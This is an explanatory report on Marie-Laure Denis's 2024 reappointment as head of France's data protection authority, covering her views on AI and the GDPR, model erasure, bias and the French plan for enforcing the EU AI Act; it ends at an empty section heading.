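# Marie-Laure Denis's 2024 reappointment hearings and what she said about AI

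## How Denis was renominated, heard and confirmed

Marie-Laure Denis became chair of the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), France's data protection authority, in February 2019. Near the end of her five-year term, President Emmanuel Macron proposed reappointing her. On 17 January 2024, the law committees of the National Assembly and the Senate heard her and voted on the proposal.

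Much of the discussion was about artificial intelligence. EU negotiators had agreed on the outline of the AI Act a month earlier, France had yet to decide who would enforce it, and the CNIL was an obvious candidate. Denis also had to explain how an authority that limits organisations to the personal data they need would deal with a technology that uses enormous amounts of data.

### The CNIL and the GDPR

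Parliament created the CNIL by a law of 6 January 1978. It is an independent administrative authority, part of the state but not under any minister's orders, and it covers every sector. The CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2023* (2024) lists its aims on the cover as protecting personal data, supporting innovation and preserving individual liberties. A college of eighteen members adopts its opinions and recommendations. A CNIL representative later told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that the college consists of four members of Parliament, six representatives of the courts, five qualified experts, two members of the state's economic and social council, and the head of the commission on access to administrative documents.

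Much of the CNIL's work is advising the government, which must consult it on certain bills and decrees and may consult it on others. The college gave 102 opinions in 2023. Denis (2024), in *Audition de Mme Marie-Laure Denis en vue de sa nomination*, her written answers to the Assembly, wanted slightly fewer requests about minor decrees. She also noted that the duty to consult does not cover a bill that authorises a data-processing scheme in principle without setting out its details. For this reason, the CNIL was not consulted on a November 2023 provision about remotely switching on electronic devices in criminal investigations.

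The CNIL also enforces the law. Anyone can complain to it, and it can inspect an organisation's documents, premises or website. The chair can then send a formal notice, which orders the organisation to comply by a deadline but does not count as a sanction. She can also refer the case to the restricted committee, a panel of the college that can impose fines. In 2023 the CNIL received about 16,000 complaints and issued 168 formal notices and 42 sanctions; conciliation settled most of the rest. Its fines since 2019 totalled €594 million, including €510 million from ten decisions against very large technology companies.

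The panel cannot fine the state. In 2023 it dealt with the use of a payroll file to send more than 2.3 million public employees a video supporting the government's pension reform. Denis told the deputies that a tenth of the complaints to the CNIL had been about this case. She had referred it to the panel, though she did not have to, and the panel issued a reprimand.

Since May 2018 the main law behind this work has been the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to any information about an identifiable person. To use such data, an organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, and must state its purpose in advance. It may process only the data that the purpose requires (data minimisation) and keep it only as long as the purpose lasts. Stricter rules cover data about health, religion, political opinion and a few other sensitive matters. People can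 ask to see the data held on them and to have it corrected or, in many cases, erased.

The GDPR also moved the first responsibility for compliance from the regulator to the organisation. A company or ministry must assess the risks of its data processing and be able to show that it complies, and many must appoint a data protection officer. In France, 39,500 organisations had such an officer in 2018 and 96,097 had one in 2023. The regulator carries out inspections, handles complaints and punishes breaches.

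Denis told the deputies that complaints had doubled since 2018. Her written figures show a rise of about 45 per cent over that period, from 11,077 to 16,109. Complaints had more than doubled since 2016, when the CNIL received 7,300.

When a company operates across the EU, the authority of the country where it has its European headquarters takes the lead. Most American technology giants chose a country other than France, so the CNIL often has to press a foreign counterpart to act. When national authorities disagree, their joint board can issue a binding decision. It had issued eleven by January 2024, most of them to the Irish authority.

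### The AI Act in January 2024

The GDPR starts from the data, while the AI Act starts from what an AI system is for and imposes stricter duties as the risk grows. At the highest level of risk, it bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems under strict duties concerning data quality, documentation, testing and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift, or because it is used in an area such as hiring, education or border control. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to lighter disclosure duties, and most other software has no new obligations. Late in the negotiations, the legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that ChatGPT runs on.

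Many AI systems come under both the GDPR and the AI Act. An employer that buys software to rank job applicants must have a lawful basis under the GDPR for processing their CVs, while the AI Act governs how the supplier builds and tests the software and how the employer supervises it. Denis stressed in her written answers that the AI Act would complement the GDPR and leave it in place.

The EU's AI Act was not yet final when Denis's reappointment hearings took place in January 2024. Negotiations were still under way the previous September, when she addressed an Assembly inquiry into AI and personal data (Denis 2023, *Audition devant la Commission des lois de l’Assemblée nationale*). A political agreement followed in December, but the European Parliament and the Council had yet to adopt a final version by the time of the hearings. Her written answers are therefore cautious, describing what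 the regulation "seems" to retain on national supervision "in its current version". Anything she said about the CNIL's powers under the Act was a forecast, and partly a bid for those powers. *Amendement n° CS224* (Terlier and Bothorel 2025) cites the finished law as Regulation 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024, five months after the hearings.

### Denis's career

Denis, a career regulator, graduated from the Institut d'études politiques in Paris in 1988, then attended the École nationale d'administration, which trains senior civil servants, and joined the Conseil d'État in 1992. The Conseil is France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, and it hears appeals against CNIL sanctions. Denis then worked in ministers' private offices and in local government.

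From 2004 to 2011, Denis sat on the broadcasting regulator, the Conseil supérieur de l'audiovisuel, where she chaired several working groups, including one on child protection. She spent the next six years at Arcep, the telecommunications and postal regulator, and from 2017 to 2019 served on the body that settles disputes and imposes sanctions in the energy sector. By the time of the hearings, she had spent twenty years in independent authorities.

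### The appointment procedure

The President appoints the chair of the CNIL, but since a 2008 constitutional reform Parliament has had a say in appointments to a list of important posts, under the fifth paragraph of Article 13 of the Constitution. The Sénat's *Compte rendu intégral* (2024) also cites the two laws of 23 July 2010 that put this rule into effect. One lists the posts, and the other names the committee responsible for each.

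Macron proposed Denis's reappointment on 21 November 2023. The Assembly's rules required the law committee to choose a rapporteur, the member who prepares the file and leads the questioning, from an opposition or minority group. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 39* (2023), the committee named Philippe Pradal on 21 December, at a five-minute meeting attended by two members, neither of them Pradal. He belonged to Horizons, which was formally a minority group but was allied with the President's party, so the rapporteur was not a political opponent of the President.

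Pradal knew the subject because he and Stéphane Rambaud, of the far-right Rassemblement national, were the rapporteurs of the Assembly's inquiry into generative AI and personal data. The committee examined their report on 14 February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 51* (2024). Denis had appeared before that inquiry in September. Pradal sent her twelve questions, the eighth on the CNIL's role in the AI Act. She replied in writing on 15 January, and the whole committee received her answers.

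The public hearing opened at nine o'clock on 17 January. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2024) reports Denis's speech, the questions and her replies at length. She reviewed her first term, then named three challenges for a second. The first was to reconcile AI with data protection. Fifteen deputies spoke after Pradal and the committee's chairman, Sacha Houlié, and eight of the fifteen mentioned AI or algorithms. Their concerns included racial bias, welfare fraud scoring, the camera trial planned for the Paris Olympics and a doctored video of Marine Le Pen. Rambaud asked whether the CNIL meant to be the policeman of generative AI.

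The format limits how much the exchange can prove. The deputies asked all their questions first, and Denis answered them in a single long reply, which covered drones, number-plate cameras, bank records and anti-doping tests along with AI. Only one deputy interrupted her, about number plates. Nobody pressed her on her answers about AI, several of which were a few sentences long. The written replies cover the AI Act much more fully.

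Only Jean-François Coulomme, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, challenged Denis personally. He remarked that she, like her predecessor, was married to a senior banker, and asked how she would make banks tell borrowers about their data rights. Denis did not respond to the remark, but cited the CNIL's nearly sixty inspections in the banking sector in five years and its 26 corrective measures there.

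The outcome was in little doubt. Laure Miller announced the support of the President's party, Rambaud said he would vote in favour, and Philippe Gosselin, of the conservative Républicains, joked about the lack of suspense. The committee deliberated in private and voted by secret ballot. Denis then went to the Senate's law committee, which was to hear her at 11:30. The account of what she said is based on the Assembly record and the written answers.

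### The votes and the decree

The Assembly's tellers waited until the Senate hearing was over to count their ballots, so that neither committee would vote knowing the other's result. Both chambers announced the figures at 12:35. Of the 44 deputies who took part in the Assembly committee's vote, 30 voted for Denis, 7 voted against, and 7 cast blank or void ballots. The Senate committee voted 31 for and 2 against, according to the Sénat's *Questions d’actualité* (2024), the summary record of that afternoon's sitting.

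Parliament can veto the appointment, but the threshold is high. Houlié told the deputies that the appointment could go ahead as long as the negative votes of the two committees, added together, did not exceed three fifths of the votes cast. The Constitution sets a slightly lower threshold, forbidding the appointment if the negative votes make up *at least* three fifths. A result of exactly three fifths would therefore block a candidate, although Houlié's wording implies otherwise.

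The two committees cast 70 votes in total, so a veto required 42 against. Nine votes, or 13 per cent, were against Denis. Macron could still have appointed her if she had lost the combined vote by 41 to 29.

The Assembly's ballots had in practice decided the matter before anyone counted them. Suppose that *n* senators had voted, every one of them against. A veto would then have required

(7 + *n*) / (37 + *n*) ≥ 3/5,

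which works out at *n* ≥ 38. With 38 hostile senators the total would have been 45 out of 75, exactly three fifths, and the difference between Houlié's wording and the Constitution's would have settled her future. But only 33 senators voted for or against. Had all 33 opposed her, the negative votes would have come to 40 out of 70, or 57 per cent, and the appointment would have stood.

The size of the majority is weak evidence of what Parliament thought of her views on AI, because the ballot was secret and concerned her whole record. Some of the deputies who questioned her most sharply about algorithms may well have voted for her.

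Macron signed the decree reappointing Denis on 30 January 2024, three days before the fifth anniversary of her first appointment. The official journal published it the next day. In its announcement, the CNIL (2024) listed AI regulation among six priorities for the new five-year term and quoted Denis as promising "pragmatic and balanced regulation".

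## Denis's case that AI and data protection can be reconciled

In her speech to the deputies, Denis listed AI first among the three challenges of a second term. Mobile apps came second, because they can get access to a phone owner's live location, microphone, photos and contacts. Protecting children online came third, although she called it probably the most urgent and most complex subject.

Other lists from the same month differ. In her written answers two days earlier, Denis had given seven possible priorities, with children first, cybersecurity second and AI third, and warned that the list was neither complete nor final. AI was also third of six in the CNIL's announcement of her reappointment, which did not include mobile apps. A year later, the CNIL's *Plan stratégique 2025-2028* (2025) put AI ahead of cybersecurity and the protection of the young, with mobile apps as a secondary theme.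 According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 24* (2025), Denis returned to the law committee on 17 December 2025 and again named AI, mobile apps and children as the priorities of her term.

### The three conflicts and the search engine precedent

Denis began by admitting that AI and the GDPR conflict in three ways, according to the Assemblée nationale record. The GDPR requires data minimisation, but AI needs gigantic quantities of data. The GDPR also obliges organisations to separate sensitive data from the rest, while AI uses all of it. Finally, people have the right to see, correct or erase their data, and Denis asked how anyone could do that among the 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) of ChatGPT. That figure was for GPT-3, and she noted that it was already out of date.

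In her answer, Denis cited search engines as a precedent. Europe adapted data protection law to them rather than banning them, and created a right to be forgotten to offset their unwanted effects. She argued that AI poses a similar but more complex challenge. The GDPR leaves room for interpretation, which a regulator can use to tell developers how to build models lawfully, with precautions beforehand and rights for individuals afterwards. The CNIL could therefore protect users without holding back a possible "French ChatGPT". She stated her premise that France and Europe ought to be able to develop this technology, but did not defend it.

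The history of the right to have search results delisted supports Denis's legal argument. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a 1995 directive, which predates Google, as including that right. The court applied an existing law to a new technology without waiting for legislators, much as Denis proposed to do with the GDPR. But this legal precedent does not show that a comparable remedy is technically possible for AI.

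### Can a model forget someone?

A search engine keeps an index, so the company can delist a page by no longer showing its link in searches for a person's name, while the page itself stays online. A trained model has no corresponding entry to remove, because each text in the training data slightly changes a great many parameters over many rounds of training. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) explains that researchers are still working on ways to trace a text's contribution.

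In September 2023, Denis told the Assembly's inquiry that an inspector has to examine a system like ChatGPT at three levels: the chat interface, the training database and the model. People can exercise their rights over what they type into the interface and, at least in principle, over the database. But correcting data inside the trained model was "technically impossible", she said, because it would mean retraining the model completely. She suggested add-on modules to correct the model's errors instead. At the January hearing, she said on this point only that the challenge was more complex than it had been with search engines.

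The right to erasure can apply to a model only if the model contains personal data. In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint board of the national authorities, whether AI models contain such data. The board replied that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), declining to give one answer for all models. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant probability both that someone could extract personal data from it and that someone could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. National authorities must judge this case by case, taking into account all the means people are reasonably likely to use.

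The EDPB also said developers may be able to rely on "legitimate interest" instead of consent as their legal ground. A developer must identify a lawful, precise and real interest, show that no less intrusive method would serve it, and weigh it against the rights of the people concerned. Building a conversational assistant can qualify. The board was also fairly lenient about past breaches. If a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the breach should not affect the model's later use. If the model still holds personal data, a company that deploys someone else's model should first check that the developer built it lawfully.

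So there was room for interpretation, as Denis had claimed in January 2024, and her European counterparts used it. The CNIL's reading of the opinion is stricter than the board's own summary. In *AI system development* (2026), its guide for developers, the CNIL concludes that the GDPR covers models trained on personal data "in most cases", whereas the board states in its summary only that such models cannot always be considered anonymous.

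Where the GDPR covers a model, the CNIL expects the developer to retrain it by default, provided the developer still has the training data. The developer may group requests and take up to three months. If it can show that retraining would be disproportionate, it may instead put effective and robust filters around the model. Whether retraining is disproportionate depends on how sensitive the data is and how much harm disclosure could do, weighed against the cost to the company. Retraining a very large model for one person is so expensive that developers of the systems Denis had in mind will probably use filters in most cases.

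A filter is quite close to delisting. The information remains in the model, as the web page remains online, but the public can no longer reach it in the usual way. Denis's analogy is therefore stronger than the technical difference suggests, at least for a model that people can use only through its developer's service. It fails for a model that anyone can download, because whoever runs the model can leave the filter out.

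Getting a filter applied may also be harder for the individual. Someone who wants a search result delisted can point to the link, but a developer that cannot find a person in its model may, under the CNIL's guidance, ask that person for the prompts that reveal the data. Even then, the model may have made up the answer from patterns in other people's data, for example by wrongly describing someone as a criminal or as dead. The CNIL accepts these limits only while current technology makes them unavoidable.

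### Minimisation, sensitive data and bias

The conflict over quantity was easier to resolve in principle. According to the CNIL, minimisation does not forbid training on very large volumes of data. Developers must decide in advance which personal data are useful, collect only those, and prefer the technique that achieves the result with the least personal data, so they should not use deep learning by default. When they gather text from the web, they should exclude sensitive material that the purpose does not require, leave out sites such as health forums where necessary, delete irrelevant data at once, and not scrape sites that block automated collection.

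The rule works well when the purpose is narrow. A general-purpose model's purpose is not, and the CNIL lets the developer define it by the type of system, such as a large language model, and what the system will be able to do. Almost any text can help train a language model, so the rule can keep out particular kinds of data but does little to limit the total amount.

In reply to a question about racial discrimination, Denis also argued that data minimisation removes some bias because it keeps only relevant data. She gave the example of a pharmaceutical laboratory that wanted to use AI to find the variables that explain prostate cancer. Its hundreds of millions of records included men without the disease, which she accepted because a system needs healthy cases to compare with the sick ones. The records also included women, whose data did not seem indispensable to her.

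Statistics support her point. Women's records would mostly teach the system that being male predicts prostate cancer, which is already known, and could make it look more accurate than it is at distinguishing one man's risk from another's. A laboratory studying inherited risk might still have a case for using some of these records, since certain gene variants raise the risk of both breast and prostate cancer. Minimisation does not rule this out, but the laboratory would have to show that it needs them.

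Racial bias is a different problem. In the same reply Denis named unrepresentative training data as a source of error, and in September 2023 she had given the example of facial recognition systems trained on too few people of certain ethnic origins. The remedy is to add data about the underrepresented groups. Detecting the bias also takes sensitive data, because it requires knowing or estimating who belongs to a minority. For example, if a tenth of suitable applicants for a job belong to a minority, a hiring tool that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of all suitable applicants could be rejecting 23 per cent of those in the minority and 3 per cent of the rest (0.1 × 23 + 0.9 × 3 = 5).

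Denis claimed only that data minimisation removes the bias that irrelevant data cause, but the bias that worried the deputies often comes from having too little data about some people. She touched on this problem when she told them that how long an organisation keeps data should depend on whether it is training a system or looking for bias. The CNIL now allows developers to label data to measure bias, but labels that reveal ethnic origin, health or religion remain forbidden in principle, with exceptions such as authorised health research. Where an exception applies, the CNIL advises objective criteria, such as recording skin colour as the colour of the pixels and not as ethnicity. That may help with photographs, but not with CVs. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, goes further and lets suppliers of high-risk systems process sensitive data exceptionally, where this is strictly necessary to detect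 and correct bias.

### The AI plan, the sandbox and the late guidance

Denis's case depended on the CNIL's ability to tell developers what the law required of them. She had set up a multidisciplinary AI department in 2023, and in May of that year the CNIL launched an AI plan. Its aims were to understand AI systems and their effects on people, guide those who build and use them, and develop methods for auditing them. The CNIL also chose three promising digital companies for a separate programme of intensive support. One was Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

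The plan also drew on the "sandbox" that the CNIL had opened in 2021. Lawyers, engineers and AI analysts advise each chosen project for six months and then give it written recommendations. The CNIL later publishes what it has learned for others in the same position. Regulatory sandboxes in many countries let companies test products under relaxed rules. Denis stressed that the French one does not, because the law gives the CNIL no power to lift legal duties, even temporarily. The edition under way at the time of the hearings dealt with AI in public services.

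By January 2024 the CNIL had taken only 12 organisations through the full programme and given lighter help to 17 more, although each call had attracted between 25 and 60 applicants. Denis told the deputies that about ten organisations benefited each year, which is consistent with these figures only if the lighter cases are included. As evidence of success, she said that exchanges ran smoothly, projects found workable solutions and participants said they were satisfied, though selected applicants who receive free advice from their regulator are likely to be satisfied. Published guidance mattered more because it could reach everyone else.

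In September 2023, Denis said that the CNIL aimed to publish its position on generative AI before the end of the year. In January 2024, she promised a set of recommendations on AI and the GDPR by the summer, and said that the first had already appeared. The CNIL partly kept that promise. By April it had adopted its *Recommandation sur l'application du RGPD au développement des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle* (2024), which covers subjects including impact assessments, design choices and the management of training data. In it, the CNIL says it will address other subjects after public consultation.

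One of the later subjects was individual rights, where Denis had used the 175 billion parameters to illustrate the conflict. An early version of this guidance is dated 2 July 2024, but the CNIL presented its new recommendations only on 7 February 2025, in *AI and GDPR* (2025). Still later, after the EDPB's opinion, the CNIL explained how developers should determine whether the GDPR covers the model itself, and added sheets on labelling data and on security. In January 2026 it had yet to publish a sheet on who is responsible for what in the chain of suppliers. Developers thus had the basic rules roughly when Denis said they would, but waited at least another six months for the hardest ones.

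### The risks she named

At the January hearing Denis said that AI undoubtedly carried risks, and she named three: errors that come from probabilistic methods, bias, and decisions made by a machine alone. In September 2023 she had given a longer list, which included lost jobs, malicious use, breaches of intellectual property and two kinds of attack. An attacker can corrupt the training data, or can give a finished system a doctored input so that it labels a picture of a panda as a monkey. She also mentioned "hallucinations", the plainly false answers that a chatbot presents as fact, and the difficulty of explaining how a system reached its result.

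Jordan Guitton, of the Rassemblement national, complained about the doctored video of Marine Le Pen and asked what the CNIL would do to have platforms remove such content quickly. Denis replied in one sentence that it would be a great step forward when some form of marking guaranteed that people could tell when AI had produced a piece of content. She did not say what the CNIL would do in the meantime. A mark also shows only where a video came from, not whether it misleads, and people who set out to deceive have good reason to avoid tools that apply marks or to remove them.

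She was more specific that June, the day after the European elections. In *Colloque Privacy Symposium 2024, Venise, Italie* (Denis, 2024), she said that the CNIL had paid particular attention to AI in campaign communication, to deepfakes, and to algorithms that profile and target voters. These algorithms fall within the CNIL's remit because targeting uses personal data. She pointed to a new EU regulation that requires political advertising to be clearly identifiable and its targeting to be based on consent.

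In December 2025 Denis's list of risks still included unexplained automated decisions, bias and the manipulation of information. She had added risks to mental health, especially for young and vulnerable people, and "shadow AI", where an employee exposes an organisation's data by using an AI agent whose security nobody has checked.

### Too strict or too accommodating?

AI developers often tell the CNIL that the GDPR is hard to apply, especially when training models. In politics, the complaint is that European rules have caused Europe to fall behind. At the December 2025 hearing, Guillaume Kasbarian, of the President's party, asked how regulation could let the French industry grow at least as fast as those in neighbouring countries.

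Denis said the AI rules could hardly have caused Europe's lag in AI, since most of them did not yet apply. She noted that Europe attracted only 5 per cent of the world's venture capital, against 50 per cent for the United States and 40 per cent for China. She also said that many citizens distrusted AI and that suitable regulation would make them more willing to accept it.

The argument about timing is sound for the AI Act but not for the GDPR, which had applied for more than seven years and is the law developers complain about to the CNIL. The investment figures show that capital is scarce in Europe, but not why. Regulation could be one of the reasons, since investors take expected rules into account. Denis allowed for this when she said regulation was probably "not the only factor" to examine. She had better evidence that the GDPR can change what companies do. She said Meta tells its users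 when it trains AI on their data and offers them a form for objecting. According to her, it does so because regulators pressed it and it did not want to lose a market of 450 million consumers.

A privacy advocate can draw the opposite conclusion from the same example, because Meta trains on the data of everyone who does not fill in the form. The CNIL likewise accepts that private developers may collect personal data from the web without consent, if they have a legitimate interest and take precautions. Its guidance also became looser on at least one point. In the July 2024 version of the CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), a developer who scrapes the web must keep the address of every page, so that people can find out where their data came from. In the January 2026 version, the CNIL considers that the GDPR does not require this much detail.

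Jean-François Coulomme, who had challenged Denis personally in 2024, pressed a more radical form of the objection in December 2025. He argued that the CNIL could never inspect everything and that the law should return to a principle of collecting only the personal data a service strictly needs. He asked whether it was time to think about restraint as well as regulation. Denis responded with security measures, such as stronger log-in checks for large databases, but did not address restraint. Her general reply to such critics was that the CNIL meant to accompany innovation with the necessary safeguards, not to slow it down. This describes her policy accurately but does not answer the objection that developers should not have the data in the first place.

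### The proposed change to the definition of personal data

By then the European Commission had proposed to simplify EU digital law, including the GDPR, through a set of texts called the digital omnibus. Denis told the deputies that she had no objection in principle to adjusting the GDPR. But she warned legislators against dismantling it in response to foreign criticism, on the assumption that this would automatically produce European champions. She also warned against narrowing its central concepts, such as the right of access and the definition of personal data. She thought weaker rules would mainly strengthen the largest technology companies.

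Denis repeated her point about the definition of personal data in an interview with the news service MLex. *EU cookie regulation at risk if centralized in Ireland* (Newman, 2026) reported in March 2026 that she thought the planned change could create legal uncertainty. The definition matters more for AI than any other term in the GDPR because it determines whether the regulation covers a dataset or model at all. Denis had proposed to settle the conflict between AI and data protection by interpreting people's rights flexibly. A narrower definition would settle part of it by removing some data from the GDPR's scope, and people would lose their rights under the regulation over those data. It would also force the CNIL to reopen guidance that had taken more than two years to write.

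## Who should enforce the AI Act in France, and with what staff

Denis expected the CNIL's AI work to extend beyond guidance on the GDPR. Each member state had to choose the authorities that would enforce the AI Act on its territory, and in her written answers she described three roles that the CNIL might play.

### Data protection, coordination and market surveillance

Data protection was the only role for the CNIL that Denis called certain. Whatever France decided about the AI Act, the CNIL would keep applying the GDPR to AI systems and explain how the two laws fit together. It had already taken positions on AI in health research, recruitment and camera systems. This role needs no new powers, because the CNIL can already order an organisation to stop processing data and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

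Whether the CNIL would also coordinate enforcement of the AI Act was a political choice. The European Commission's 2021 draft called for a national supervisory authority in each country, which would normally also have checked AI systems on the market. Denis noted that the text of January 2024 seemed to keep only a lighter form of this authority, the single point of contact, which deals with the public and other EU bodies on the country's behalf. A government can also ask the contact point to coordinate the other national authorities, but the AI Act gives it no power to overrule them.

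Market surveillance authorities hold most of the enforcement powers. Market surveillance comes from product safety law, under which inspectors check products already on sale, such as toys or lifts. The authorities can demand an AI system's technical documentation and training data, and in some cases its source code. They can order the supplier to correct or withdraw the system. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches.

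The authorities for products already under EU safety law were mostly known, but each state had to choose one for the other high-risk areas. Denis wrote that the CNIL could oversee biometric systems and those that serve core state functions. According to the Assemblée nationale record, she mentioned surveillance, immigration control and justice at the hearing. The final AI Act requires states to entrust oversight of high-risk systems for policing, border control and justice to their data protection authority or to a body with equivalent independence.

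### The case for the CNIL as coordinator

Denis made a modest case for giving the CNIL the coordinating role. It already had expertise in AI, she wrote, and had long worked with other regulators because the GDPR applies to every sector. It was working on the protection of minors with Arcom, the audiovisual and digital regulator, and on online scams with the DGCCRF, the economy ministry's directorate for competition, consumer protection and fraud control.

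She also cited four bodies in support. The European data protection authorities had argued in June 2021 that such authorities should supervise AI, because regulating AI and regulating data are so closely linked. In August 2022, a Conseil d'État study requested by the Prime Minister proposed the CNIL as France's supervisory authority. The Conseil wanted a single institution to be responsible for both protecting fundamental rights and encouraging innovation. Denis said that the Senate's European affairs committee and the Défenseure des droits (the national ombudsman, who also deals with discrimination) took the same view in 2023.

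This support carries some weight but is somewhat dated. All four bodies gave their views before the political agreement of December 2023, and the Conseil d'État and the European authorities had in mind the stronger supervisor proposed in the original draft. The European authorities also had an interest in the outcome, because they were recommending themselves. The Conseil d'État had no such interest, but it warned that a central role in AI could require reorganising the CNIL, a point Denis repeated.

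Giving a privacy regulator this job raises two serious objections. First, the AI Act is largely a product safety law, and some of the systems it covers, such as software that controls a lift or a water network, may use no personal data. Experience with the GDPR is of limited help with those systems. Denis accepted part of this point in the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), where she described market surveillance as a new line of work for her staff. The second objection concerns trust, because a company that asks for advice on the AI Act may reveal a breach of the GDPR to the institution that can fine it.

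### The Dutch model and the safety institute

The Dutch system is a possible answer to the objection about trust. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has a department that coordinates the oversight of algorithms and is structurally separate from the authority's GDPR work. Denis told the deputies that France might take inspiration from this arrangement.

A separate department can build its own team of specialists, and companies can discuss the AI Act with people who do not investigate GDPR complaints. But the department still answers to the same leadership as the GDPR investigators and competes with them for budget. Separation would reassure companies only if the CNIL also had clear rules on what the two sides could tell each other. Denis did not discuss this, and she left the decision on the CNIL's role to the government and Parliament.

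She also expected new bodies, particularly for general-purpose models. She wrote that France might want a national AI safety institute like those proposed in the United States and Britain. France created one in January 2025, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA). It is a partnership of existing public bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN, the state's centre of expertise on digital platforms, but the CNIL was not a founding member. INESIA evaluates AI systems and does research, but does not enforce the AI Act.

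### Proposals to change the CNIL

Four weeks after the hearing, Denis's rapporteur went further than she had. In *Rapport d'information sur les défis de l'intelligence artificielle générative*, Pradal and Rambaud (2024) proposed turning the CNIL into a High Authority for data protection and the control of generative AI. It would have many experts able to examine complex algorithms, and would coordinate its work with Arcom.

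Pradal and Rambaud argued that personal data matter at every stage of generative AI, from training to the finished text or image, and that only the CNIL had the expertise to judge whether a model complied with the GDPR. Their hearings had convinced them that the CNIL's thinking was mature, while most of the other administrations they consulted showed little enthusiasm. Businesses, however, seemed to doubt that the CNIL had the means to supervise the sector, and Pradal and Rambaud also found its resources insufficient, though they considered its advice useful.

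Their argument is convincing about the GDPR but less so about the AI Act, which puts the European Commission in charge of enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. A French High Authority could have examined how companies in France used generative AI, but it could not have become the main AI Act regulator of the firms that build the largest models.

The government's AI commission, led by the economist Philippe Aghion and the technology executive Anne Bouverot, was more concerned with the CNIL's attitude. In March 2024 it recommended adding innovation to the CNIL's legal objectives. A bill to simplify economic life included a similar idea, under which the CNIL would take innovation into account in all its work. Senators added wording specifically about AI, but in March 2025 the deputies Terlier and Bothorel got an amendment adopted that removed that wording. They considered it redundant,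 unfair to other technologies, and premature, because another law would have to divide the AI Act's powers among several authorities by 2 August 2025.

### The plan of September 2025

The government missed that deadline. On 9 September 2025 the DGCCRF and the Directorate-General for Enterprises (DGE), also in the economy ministry, presented a plan that relied on existing regulators. The plan named seventeen market surveillance authorities, according to *EU AI Act Implementation*, an analysis on the site AI-Regulation. The figure of about twenty that a deputy cited to Denis that December is a looser count.

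The plan gave strategic coordination to the DGE, which would also represent France on the European AI Board, and operational coordination to the DGCCRF. The law firm Goodwin (2025) identified the DGCCRF as the single point of contact. France thus chose to coordinate enforcement from inside a ministry instead of through the CNIL, whereas Denis had suggested an independent authority. A practical justification is that the DGCCRF already inspects consumer products and is familiar with market surveillance.

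The CNIL did better on market surveillance. The DGCCRF and DGE chart (2025) divides the high-risk areas outside existing product law as follows:

| Area | Proposed authority |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | CNIL |
| Critical infrastructure | Security officials of the economy and ecology ministries |
| Education | CNIL |
| Vocational training | DGCCRF |
| Hiring and management of workers | CNIL |
| Financial services from financial institutions | ACPR, the banking and insurance supervisor |
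| Other essential private and public services | CNIL |
| Law enforcement | CNIL |
| Border control | CNIL |
| Systems that judicial authorities use | Conseil d'État, Cour de cassation and Cour des comptes |
| Other systems in the administration of justice | CNIL |
| Democratic processes | CNIL and Arcom |

This would give the CNIL a wider remit than Denis forecast in January 2024. It adds schools, hiring and most essential services to the state functions she named, and so covers many more private suppliers. The CNIL would also enforce several of the AI Act's bans, including the one on social scoring. It would oversee fifteen uses of AI, compared with fourteen for the DGCCRF and seven for Arcom, according to *EU AI Act Implementation*. The DGCCRF and Arcom would share almost all of theirs with at least one other authority.

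Guillaume Kasbarian asked Denis at the December 2025 hearing who would do what. She replied that the complexity was normal for product regulation, where medicines and toys already have different regulators, and that the plan included coordinating bodies. She also cited the CNIL's work with algorithm suppliers for the Paris Olympics as evidence that it was ready, according to the Assemblée nationale record. The comparison with toys works for a product that belongs to one sector, but a general tool sold for both hiring and vocational training would come under the CNIL for one use and the DGCCRF for the other. The two regulators might interpret the same duty differently.

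The plan is meant to ease the shortage of specialists by pooling them. ANSSI and PEReN would provide technical support to all the authorities, so none would need its own team to test models. This matters for the smaller regulators, some of which would oversee only one use of AI.

### A plan without a law

The plan needed Parliament's approval. Bertuzzi reported in *France eyes decentralized EU AI Act enforcement in draft national law* (September 2025) that it had arrived late and amid political turmoil, but that observers expected Parliament to treat it as a technical matter, which could speed its adoption. The government first included the designations in a bill to adapt French law to EU law, then removed them from the version it submitted to Parliament that November. In December, Denis was still telling deputies what the CNIL would do if Parliament designated it.

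The position had not changed when the CNIL published its annual report in May 2026. Denis wrote there that the executive had given the CNIL four roles in AI, subject to Parliament's confirmation: data protection, enforcement of the AI Act's bans, market surveillance of many high-risk systems, and protection of fundamental rights. MLex's *High-risk AI regulation is priority this year, CNIL says in annual report* (2026) prematurely described the CNIL as the designated authority.

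The fundamental rights role was the only one that was both new and already official. Bird & Bird's *Is there a specific enacted legislation regulating AI in your jurisdiction?* lists three French authorities with this role: the CNIL, the DGCCRF and the Défenseur des droits. They can demand the documentation that suppliers of high-risk systems must keep and can ask a market surveillance authority to have a system tested, but the role does not allow them to fine anyone under the AI Act.

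Other countries were also late. Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, found that some member states had not finalised their designations a week before the August 2025 deadline. Because France had no designated authority, nobody there could impose the AI Act's fines for social scoring, even though the Act's bans had applied since February 2025. The CNIL could act against such a system under the GDPR if it used personal data, as almost any scoring of individuals would, but the maximum fine was lower.

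### The postponement of July 2026

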